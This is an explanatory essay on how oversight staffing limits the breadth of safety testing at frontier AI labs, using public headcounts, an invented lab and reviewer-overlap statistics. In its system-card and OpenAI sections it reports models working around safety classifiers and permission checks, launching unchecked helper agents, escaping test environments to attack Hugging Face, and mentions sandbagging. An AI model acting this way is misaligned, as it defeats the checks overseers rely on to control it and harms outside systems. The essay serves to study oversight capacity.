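# Does headcount limit the breadth of oversight a frontier lab can perform?

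## Oversight work at a frontier lab and the staff time it takes

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a broad, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places some duties only on "large" developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold depends on how many people at the company work on safety.

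Oversight is the work of finding out what a model can do and what it does, guarding it, and stopping or correcting what is wrong. A lab's oversight staff are the people whose main job is this work. They are usually counted in full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one.

The question of whether headcount limits the breadth of oversight has two parts. The first is whether a lab with fewer oversight staff covers fewer risks. The second is whether headcount is the tightest limit, rather than calendar time, computing power, expertise, access to the model or the authority to delay a release. The answers can differ. A lab might lose a lot of coverage if half its testers left but gain almost nothing if their number doubled, because tests were already waiting for computing power.

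### The work

In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed nine processes for labs to adopt. Six kinds of work matter for counting staff.

- Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or cause harm, in order to find faults before others do.
- Evaluations are repeatable tests of what a model can do or tends to do. People design them, run them and decide what a score means.
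- Security keeps thieves, careless insiders and the model itself away from things they should not reach, above all the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- Monitoring follows models in use, inside the lab and outside it. Automated checks do most of the reading and pass doubtful cases, called alerts, to a person for a decision.
- Review of safety claims means that someone other than the claim's author checks the argument that a model is safe enough to train further or to release.
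- Channels for objection give staff who think a decision is wrong somewhere to take the matter. California's act has protected whistleblowers at these companies since January 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.

Review is likely to take more time than it used to. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Writing it takes staff time, and so does having other people check it for flaws.

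### One model from training to release

A system card is a report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards that a lab publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, illustrates where oversight involves people.

Anthropic took snapshots of the model at several points in training and tested more than one of them. It also tested a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals to discuss pathogens would hide the model's knowledge of them. Each additional version adds to the testing work. Anthropic also engages outside crowd workers through data-work platforms to help with safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

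Specialists then tested how much the model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and scored that help from 0 to 4. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable colleague, and the third gave it a zero. A lab that had asked only one of them would not have known how unreliable that score was.

In another exercise, one of the few with a time figure, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease, and independent specialists graded the plans. If each team was a pair, the participants spent about 160 hours in total, not counting recruiting, briefing and grading. Anthropic released version 5.2 two months later. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from that model's card describing two scenarios, each with 16 participants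 and the same 16-hour limit, for a total of up to 512 hours. Many of the people in such exercises come from outside the lab, so its headcount may not include them.

Anthropic also monitored the model in internal use and caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. Reading a small sample by hand is unlikely to find behaviour that rare, so automated checks have to find the candidates, and people then have to work out what happened and how much it matters. One of the external evaluators, organisations outside the lab that test its models or review its safety claims, saw the model use a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic had to judge how serious this was and rated the severity as low.

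The lab then has to decide from the evidence whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, calls the marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes" because, in his view, Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but he wants to know what higher number would have changed the result. Hiring more testers would not supply that number, because it has to come from whoever sets the threshold.

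Oversight work continues after a model is released. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid response to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and protection against theft of the weights among the measures it maintains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly covers the stages from research through internal and external deployment to incident response. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers in California must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

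### An invented lab

The lab in the table below is invented. It has a staff of 60, who each work 1,600 hours a year, and it releases six models a year. The staff size is a round number to keep the arithmetic easy, not an estimate of any real company's.

| Invented lab | Staff | Hours a year | Hours per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 20 | 32,000 | 5,333 |
| Evaluations | 20 | 32,000 | 5,333 |
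| Security | 10 | 16,000 | 2,667 |
| Checking alerts | 10 | 16,000 | 2,667 |
| Total | 60 | 96,000 | 16,000 |

The figure of 16,000 hours per release somewhat overstates the time available for overseeing a particular model. Security work and alert handling continue whether or not a release is near, so only the 40 red-teamers and evaluators can focus on that model, which leaves about 10,667 hours. Nobody in the table has reviewing safety claims or hearing objections as their main job, so as this lab is set up, staff have to take time from other work to do either.

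Against these totals, the 160 hours of Anthropic's crop-disease exercise would be 1% of the staff hours budgeted for a release, and the 512 hours of its successor would be about 3%. Both figures cover only one method of checking one family of risks.

### Breadth and depth, headcount and hours

Breadth of oversight is how many different risks, settings and methods of checking a lab covers, and depth is how closely it examines each. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers several risks, including cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each risk can arise in a chat window, a coding agent or a browser, and can be tested in more than one way, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

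Suppose the invented lab covers four risks in five settings by two methods. That is 40 combinations, and its 10,667 hours allow about 267 for each. If it adds two more risks without hiring anyone, it has 60 combinations and about 178 hours for each. Its oversight is nominally 50% broader, but each of the original 40 combinations gets a third less time.

A lab with a small oversight staff may still cover a long list of risks but examine each one only briefly, which is harder to spot from outside than a short list. Asking whether headcount limits breadth is therefore useful only if the standard of review is held fixed. If working methods don't change, cutting staff must eventually reduce the number of risks a lab can review to that standard, because hours are finite. It is less clear how steeply coverage falls, because reviewers who look at the same thing tend to find many of the same faults.

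Labs openly trade some breadth of oversight for staff time. Anthropic notes that it may skip high-effort work on models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. One example is uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. Skipping them seems a sensible way to save expert time, but it depends on knowing beforehand which models do not push the frontier.

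Headcount also doesn't show how many hours each release gets. If the invented lab went from six releases a year to eight with the same staff, its hours per release would fall from 16,000 to 12,000, which is what a staff of 45 could give each of six releases. An assessor who looked only at the payroll would miss this drop. Headcount still matters separately from hours because different people can bring different expertise. A virologist and a network intrusion specialist working 800 hours each supply the same 1,600 hours as one full-time virologist, but they can cover two risks instead of one.

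### Why twice the staff is not twice the output

In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is known as Brooks's law. The first reason Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* gives is that newcomers take time to become productive. They have to learn about the work done so far, and teaching them takes time from the people who were already doing the work.

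Coordination also takes staff time, and it continues after the training period. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the invented lab's red team of 20 has 190 pairs and a team of 40 has 780, about four times as many. If each member spends ten hours a year coordinating with every other member (about twelve minutes a week), coordination takes 190 of each person's 1,600 hours in the team of 20 and leaves the team 28,200 hours for red-teaming. In the team of 40, it takes 390 hours per person and leaves 48,400. Doubling the staff therefore adds only about 72% more red-teaming hours.

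The ten hours are an assumption, and a good manager would split a team of 40 into groups so that most pairs never needed to meet. Brooks himself called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) point out that software studies with similar methods and data disagree on whether larger teams are less productive. Oversight may well lose less time to coordination than software does, at least when the extra people cover different risks, because they can mostly work separately. They still need to coordinate when someone has to combine their findings into one judgement about one model, a week before release.

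### What else can run out first

Headcount limits a lab's oversight if adding staff, and changing nothing else, would let the lab cover more. Someone judging a lab can check this by asking what ten more people would do right away. If they would have to wait to start work, headcount is not the limit.

Testers might have to wait for the model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities came to light only after two months, according to TechBriefly's (2025) account of the same story. Extra testers can do more in a few days, but they cannot fit a two-month search into that time if each step depends on the one before. If the invented lab's final snapshot is ready two weeks before release,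 its 40 red-teamers and evaluators have about 2,460 hours with the version that customers will get, less than a quarter of the hours budgeted for that release. They have to spend the rest on earlier snapshots or on preparation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk work before the final training run to lighten the load near the end.

Shortages of computing power and expertise can limit oversight at the same time. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and alter, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that it did not ask outsiders to repeat the experiment because the work needed infrastructure and technical skill that few organisations outside the major labs have. More assessors would not have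 made up for the lack of infrastructure. Outside assessors instead reviewed the method over several weeks, and their comments changed the final procedure.

It is harder to judge how much oversight depends on expert staff, because models now supply some expertise. In Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, the teams with plant specialists scored only slightly higher than the generalists, and the graders could not reliably tell which was which. But the specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged, and across its red-teaming Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors. The exercise had only five teams, but it suggests that generalists with a good model cannot fully replace specialists in oversight, which depends on catching errors.

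Access matters most for people outside the lab. OpenAI gave some external evaluators early versions of GPT-5, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. Some signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, may be visible only in that reasoning, so an evaluator with 200 staff but no access to it could miss what one person with access would see. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work from a secure environment on its premises. Arrangements like this depend largely on the lab's consent. The bill behind California's act once required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

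The remaining factor is authority over releases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. However many faults the testers find, the release goes ahead unless someone in that chain stops it. Labs do sometimes slow down. In August 2026, after early evidence that a coming model might reach the framework's "Critical" level of cyber capability, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of development. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

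The power to delay releases also lets a lab free up staff time. If the hypothetical lab dropped one of its six releases, each of the other five would get 19,200 hours instead of 16,000. To give all six releases 19,200 hours each, the lab would have to hire and train twelve more people.

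## Counting the people who do oversight

To judge oversight coverage from headcount, an assessor has to decide which jobs count as oversight, convert the staff to full-time equivalents, subtract the time they spend on research or product work, and divide the remainder by the number of models the lab releases. Published counts rarely go beyond the first step, and even on that step two counts of OpenAI's staff differ by a factor of eight.

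### From a payroll to hours per release

In practice, a job can be counted as oversight if a model would be less thoroughly tested, less well guarded or less closely watched were the person in that job to stop work for a month. Red-teamers pass this test, and so do the engineers who protect a model's weights. Most alignment researchers, who look for ways to train models to behave as people intend, don't pass it, even if their work makes the models of two years from now much safer. Content moderators are harder to classify because some of their work oversees the model, such as checking whether it helped someone plan an attack, and some only polices customers, such as closing spam accounts.

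Suppose the invented lab employs 20 alignment researchers and 25 people who handle spam, payment fraud and complaints, in addition to its 60 oversight staff. Its recruiters could truthfully tell applicants that 105 people there work on safety.

It is also unrealistic for all 60 to work full-time and do nothing but oversight. If ten of the red-teamers worked half-time, the lab would have five fewer full-time equivalents. If the 20 evaluators also spent a quarter of their hours writing papers or helping product teams, it would lose another five. The lab would still have 60 oversight staff, but they would do the work of 50 full-time staff.

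| Invented lab, six releases a year | Full-time equivalents | Hours per release |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who works on "safety" | 105 | 28,000 |
| Oversight staff | 60 | 16,000 |
| Oversight staff, if some worked part-time or did other work | 50 | 13,333 |

An outsider can guess at the top row from job titles. The bottom row depends on how people spend their weeks, which only they and their managers know, often only roughly. A board member or regulator can ask for that information but should expect an estimate.

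Dividing by releases also requires a rule for what counts as a release. Since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, it seems fair to count them once for tests of the model's capabilities and twice for tests of the safeguards. A small update to an existing model might count as half a release. The exact rule matters less than using the same one every year, because a lab that changes it can appear to gain or lose staff time per release without hiring or dismissing anyone.

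### The public figures

The best-known count of safety staff comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or about 3.4% of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees. Mentat also gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

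These numbers are less precise than they look. In the column, Olson calls the basis "a rough estimate of how these companies are staffed" and writes that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) repeated the comparison a few days later without the "might". Mentat points out that the tally doesn't define "safety role", although alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety (the policing of misuse and abuse on a product) are different jobs. The 3.4% figure is good enough to show that safety staff are a small minority at these companies, but not to compare two labs or one year with the next.

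*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its figure for OpenAI is only 25, made up of 15 technical staff and ten in governance, compared with 200 in Olson's count. It lists 30 technical staff and ten in governance at Google DeepMind, and 40 technical staff at Anthropic.

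Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what they call an intuitive guess. For the labs, the technical figure covers teams that work full-time on safety research or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The author says that many other employees may do some safety work, and that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be too low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author had raised the numbers for past years and inferred that the current ones might be 50 to 100% too low, though the author attributed part of the revision to a change of method.

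Even doubling the estimate for OpenAI would give only 50 people. Hiring between 2025 and March 2026 could explain some of the remaining gap, but a fourfold increase in about a year seems unlikely, so most of it probably comes from different definitions. Neither figure is a count of oversight staff. The narrow figure includes researchers who may never test a model before its release and leaves out people who protect the weights or check alerts. The broad one could include almost anyone with "safety" in a job title.

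The 2026 rows below are Olson's figures as Mentat reports them, and the 2025 rows are estimates from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| Organisation | People | Year | Work counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs together | about 373 | 2026 | Safety, undefined |
| OpenAI | about 200 | 2026 | Safety, undefined |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | 2026 | Safety, undefined |
| OpenAI | 25 | 2025 | 15 technical, 10 governance |
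| Google DeepMind | 40 | 2025 | 30 technical, 10 governance |
| Anthropic | 40 | 2025 | Technical |
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 | 2025 | 50 technical, 25 governance |
| European AI Office | 50 | 2025 | Governance |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 10 | 2025 | Governance |
| METR | 31 | 2025 | Evaluations |
| Goodfire | 29 | 2025 | Interpretability |
| Apollo Research | 19 | 2025 | Evaluations |
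| Transluce | 15 | 2025 | Interpretability |

The table lists more technical staff at the UK's institute, a government body that tests frontier models, than the same author estimates for any of the labs. The definition partly explains this, because it counts most of such an institute's work as safety work but excludes most of a lab's.

METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, the four organisations embedded at OpenAI, had about 94 people between them in 2025, fewer than half of the 200 Olson counted at OpenAI alone. They may have grown since, but they also do their own research and work with other labs, so the time they can spend on one OpenAI model must be far less than 94 people's full working hours. External evaluators can add methods and expertise that a lab lacks, but at this size they could not replace a large part of its own oversight staff.

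### Total staff, and why the ratio moves

Total employment is much easier to establish than safety staffing, at least for a publicly traded company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's registration filing. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gave the same total on the day the shares began trading. The latest total for OpenAI is older and less reliable. Intelligibberish put it at about 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI accounted for 4,500 of the 11,000 people in Olson's count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had about 6,500 between them, which is only a loose guide to the size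 of any one of them.

Anthropic's safety and total headcounts come from different dates, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of staff working on safety at any actual date. The estimate of 40 safety researchers is at least nine months older than the total of 5,300 employees, and the company grew more than fivefold in 21 months. Forty people would be about 0.8% of 5,300 employees, but 4.3% of the 940 employees Anthropic had in late 2024.

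The ratio of safety staff to total staff can mislead even when both numbers are current. OpenAI's 200 safety staff were about 4.4% of its 4,500 employees. If the company grew to 8,000 and the safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall to 2.5%, and keeping it at 4.4% would take about 356 people. Yet the same 200 could test the same model just as thoroughly as before. OpenAI planned to hire in sales, product, engineering and research, according to Intelligibberish, and hiring a salesperson doesn't reduce the red team's capacity. Both companies have grown on this scale before. The Information once reported that Anthropic had gone from 85 employees to 300 within a year while OpenAI went from 375 to 770, so a safety team that doubled could have become a smaller share of staff at either company.

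A falling share of safety staff can still be a problem. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, found that the growth in labs' job adverts was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI in their companies. Each of those engineers may help connect a model to tools and data that nobody at the lab has tested it with, and every new customer adds use that someone has to monitor. If the invented lab's sales staff brought in customers who used the model in a sixth setting, the lab would have 48 combinations of risk, setting and method to cover instead of 40, and the hours for each would fall from 267 to 222. Hiring outside safety can therefore add to the work of oversight, but the number of settings and the volume of use measure that added work more directly than the share of staff who work on safety.

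### Who the counts include and leave out

OpenAI uses the word "safety" broadly. Its job advert *Data Scientist, Safety* describes safety teams that deal with misuse and misalignment, intercept fraud and abuse, and protect vulnerable users. OpenAI was hiring for several of them, including Safety Systems, Integrity and Product Policy. A count of everyone on these teams could plausibly reach 200 while including few people who ever test a model for dangerous abilities. Some fraud work is oversight, since fraudsters use models too, so an assessor would have to look at what people do, not just which department they work in.

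Counts by department also miss people. OpenAI's job advert *Analytics Engineer, Safety Systems* is for a role on the Safety Systems team, but the company lists it under Applied AI Engineering. A count based on the safety department's payroll might leave this engineer out, although a search for "safety" in job titles would probably include them. Many companies put security staff in yet another department. Software engineers who build a classifier into a product, and outside specialists whom the lab pays by the day, may do weeks of oversight work a year without appearing in any safety count.

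The figure of two or three for xAI probably reflects a narrow definition as well. xAI advertised for a *Manager, Safety Operations* to lead a team of analysts who train and refine Grok, its chatbot, to enforce the terms of service. A manager and three analysts would already outnumber the reported safety team. That does not make xAI's oversight strong, because a lab can employ many people to enforce its terms and still have almost nobody looking for dangerous abilities that the terms don't mention. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", though this person was describing the company's standards and gave no staff count.

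A single total can hide the loss of one speciality. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most work) had left. If OpenAI had replaced them all with fraud analysts, it could have reported no change in safety staff. To judge breadth, an assessor needs the numbers by type of work, and also the names for small teams, because one resignation would halve a team of two virologists.

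Job adverts can fill some gaps in the public record. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes the daily archive it keeps of jobs advertised by OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside a company database that includes staff. But adverts show vacancies rather than current staff, and Epoch AI warns that a team with 20 vacancies could be either large and growing or brand new. The archive is therefore better for spotting a change of direction, such as a lab no longer advertising for red-teamers, than for estimating how many red-teamers a lab has.

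### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity, to reduce harms in areas ranging from users' mental health to cybersecurity. Over the following months, the company reorganized much of the structure around that job. In February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, made the team's leader chief futurist and moved the other members to different divisions, according to San Francisco Download's *OpenAI shuts down safety team as AI race intensifies* (2026).

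In July OpenAI merged safety with research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, drew on Wired's reporting of the memo and added that this was the second such merger in less than two years. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work had included evaluations for dangerous abilities, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

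In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the Financial Times account, then added OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". A spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

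In both accounts, senior staff each take charge of a subject such as biology or cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts conflict on whether a Preparedness team still exists. Some of that disagreement may be about wording, since OpenAI can call a group of leaders with the same boss a team and a reporter can reasonably disagree. A count of staff by team name would have shown the whole Preparedness team disappearing one day and returning the next, even though the same people kept working. Measuring coverage requires knowing how many hours those people spent on catastrophic risks before July and how many they spend now, which team names and reporting lines don't show.

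There are decent arguments for spreading the work out. A biologist who sits with the researchers training a model may hear about a new ability months before a separate team would, and may get a problem fixed during training instead of writing it up afterwards. Specialists also spend less time explaining their subject to colleagues from other fields.

One danger of placing evaluators in research teams is that they gradually take on those teams' own work. Suppose the invented lab broke up its evaluations team of 20 and placed five evaluators in each of four research teams. If each evaluator came to spend one day a week on the new team's projects, without any manager having decided on it, the lab would lose 6,400 hours of evaluation a year. That is about 1,067 hours per release, the time it budgets for four of its 40 combinations. The lab would still have 60 oversight staff, so the loss would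 not appear in its headcount.

Risks that cross subjects are also easier to miss. The invented lab's four risks form six pairs, and if each risk has its own leader, nobody is responsible for a pair unless someone assigns it. A model that breaks into a laboratory's computers to get pathogen data would concern both the cyber and biology leaders, and each might assume the other had tested for it. Constantin argues that no single team at OpenAI now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, since all the leaders report to her, and that its Safety Advisory Group still looks at models across risks. The strength of that answer depends on whether Jain or the group has staff with time to look for gaps between subjects, rather than just read what each leader sends up. An assessor could start with the Hugging Face attack, which involved both a test environment that failed to contain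 the models and the models' ability to break into other systems. The assessor could ask who was responsible for that combination in June and who is responsible now.

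## How many more faults each added reviewer finds

Doubling the number of people who examine a model usually turns up more faults, but fewer than twice as many, because the new reviewers repeat some of their colleagues' reports. To judge what a small oversight staff misses, an assessor needs to know how much reviewers' findings overlap and whether some faults would be missed by every reviewer. Most of the measurements come from software, where people have counted inspectors' findings since the 1970s.

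### The detection formula

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of faults the reviewer finds. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each one, regardless of what the others find. The first reviewer finds about 30. The second also finds about 30, but the first has already found 30% of those, or about nine, so together they find about 51.

In general, a reviewer who finds a fault with probability *p* misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one of them finds it is

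1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.3, one reviewer finds 30% of the faults, two find 51%, four find 76% and eight find 94%. Each reviewer finds about 30 of every 100 faults, but only two or three of those the eighth reviewer finds are new.

The same arithmetic shows how losing staff affects the share of faults found. If all 20 red-teamers at the invented lab examined the same thing, cutting the team to ten would lower that share from 99.9% to 97%. If they worked in five groups of four, each on a different part of the model, halving every group would lower the share from 76% to 51%. An assessor therefore can't tell how much half a team would miss without knowing how many people examine each part.

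A smaller team can also find as many faults as a larger one if its reviewers are better. Two people who each find half the faults find 75% between them, about as many as four people who each find 30%.

### Faults that everyone misses

The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that reviewers miss faults independently of one another. Neither assumption is likely to be true. A shared blind spot is a fault that several reviewers miss for the same reason, and adding more reviewers like them does not help find it. If everyone on a red team writes prompts only in English, for example, they will all miss a fault that appears only in Thai.

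Suppose 20 of the 100 faults are in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each of the other 80. Eight reviewers then find 75 faults instead of 94, and adding reviewers with the same blind spot could never raise the total above 80.

Faults that are merely hard to find have a similar effect at first. The last column of the table shows a case in which half the faults are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding any given easy fault and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one.

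| Reviewers | All faults alike | A fifth invisible to everyone | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| 8 | 94% | 75% | 78% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 80% | 91% |

With eight reviewers, the last two columns are only three points apart. A lab at that stage would see fewer new faults with each added reviewer and would have trouble telling which situation it was in. Eight more reviewers would find another 13 faults if the remaining ones were hard to find, but only about four if a fifth were invisible. In the second case, the lab would do better to bring in someone who works differently.

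There is some evidence that reviewers share blind spots. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues note that developers reviewing code often miss even well-known, easily detected security holes, and cite initial evidence that this may be largely due to reviewers' mental attitude and common practices. If so, a second developer with the same attitude and habits would probably miss the same holes.

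### Estimating the faults still hidden

A lab can't calculate its detection rate directly because it doesn't know how many faults its model has. It can estimate the rate by having two people examine the same thing separately and seeing how often they find the same faults. Ecologists count animals in much the same way, by marking and releasing some and then checking what share of the next catch is already marked. The method is called capture-recapture, and software inspectors have used it since 1992, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026).

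Suppose one red-teamer at the invented lab finds 12 faults, another finds ten, and four faults are on both lists. The second red-teamer found four of the first one's 12, or a third. If that person finds a third of all faults, and found ten, there must be about 30 in total. The two lists contain 18 different faults, which leaves about 12 that neither person found. In symbols, if the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults and share *m*, the estimated total is

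*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. A common variant, the Chapman estimate, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives about 28 faults in this example and still works when the lists share no faults.

An outside assessor could do this calculation without seeing any of the faults. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs only the number of defects found by the first inspector alone, by the second alone and by both, which are eight, six and four in the example. A lab might agree to share these counts with a regulator even if it refused to describe its model's weaknesses.

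However, the estimate is fragile because the numbers are small. If the two red-teamers had shared six faults instead of four, the estimated total would have been 20, and if they had shared two it would have been 60. A couple of lucky finds could therefore determine whether the search looks nearly finished or looks as if it has missed two-thirds of the faults. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. The invented lab's red team has 5,333 hours per release, or about 133 for each of the lab's 40 combinations of risk, setting and method. Four red-teamers sharing each combination would have about 33 hours apiece. It would probably be more practical to have four people check a few combinations this way and let the rest of the team work as usual.

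The estimate comes out too low when some faults are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones and their lists overlap more than they would if all faults were equally hard. With the half-easy, half-hard faults in the table above, two reviewers would find 30 each and share about 13, so they would estimate 69 faults when there were really 100. Together they would have found 47, and would think 22 remained when the true number was 53. The estimate also leaves out faults in a shared blind spot, since no reviewer lists them.

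Statistical models can allow for some of this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), a paper on software testing by large groups of outside workers, sorts these models into four types, according to whether they assume that bugs differ in how easy they are to find and whether they assume that workers differ in skill. It cites a review in which the most effective estimators allowed for one of these differences. None of the models can count faults that every worker is certain to miss.

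Other problems push the estimate up. If two reviewers divide the work between them, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate of hidden faults will be much too high. False reports have the same effect, because one reviewer's mistake is unlikely to be on the other's list. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where they already knew how often one file used a statement from another. About 18% of the uses that a simple text search reported were false, and the resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number. In the red-teaming example, if two of the second person's ten reports had turned out not to be faults, the estimate would have fallen from 30 to 24, so a lab has to check the reports before it counts the overlap.

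### What software inspections found

In laboratory experiments with code, individual inspectors usually caught 40% of the defects or fewer, according to Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives a mean of 34% and a median of 30% for inspections and reviews, so 0.3 is a reasonable working value for *p*. But the survey's results ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%, and some of the inspections may have involved more than one person, which would make the rate for a single reviewer lower.

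People also vary widely on the same task. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, planted 18 errors in a short program and gave it to 20 computer science students. The best student found 61% of the errors and the worst two found 22%. The best student also worked the longest, for 98 minutes, while the worst two stopped after 21 and 43 minutes, so some of the gap was probably due to time spent rather than skill.

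In laboratory experiments, adding people helped, but by less than the formula predicts. Panko describes an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals caught 23% of the errors planted in a program and teams of three caught 44%. The formula predicts 54% for three independent reviewers. In Panko's own experiment, people first worked alone to find errors in a spreadsheet, then met in groups of three to pool their results and look for more. They caught 63% alone and 83% in groups, about a third more, but the formula predicts 95% for three independent reviewers. The extra finds were mostly errors that individuals had the most trouble spotting, which makes them more valuable than the same number of easy finds.

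If all the other errors were equally easy to find, a blind spot that explained these shortfalls would have had to hide about 45% of the errors in Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment from every reviewer, and about 16% in Panko's. The true shares were probably smaller, because differences in how hard errors are to find can produce the same pattern. Still, a blind spot covering a fifth of all faults seems plausible.

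In Weller's industrial data, which Panko also reports, teams of three found errors in 1.8% of lines of code and teams of four in 2.8%, about 56% more. Under the formula with *p* = 0.3, a fourth reviewer should add only about 16%. Weller's figures come from three years of inspection records and measure errors found per line, not the share of existing errors found, so one explanation is that larger teams inspected worse code.

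Weller's figures are more useful for comparing extra people with extra time.

| Errors found per 100 lines | Under 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or more |
|---|---|---|
| Team of three | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Team of four | 3.1 | 2.5 |

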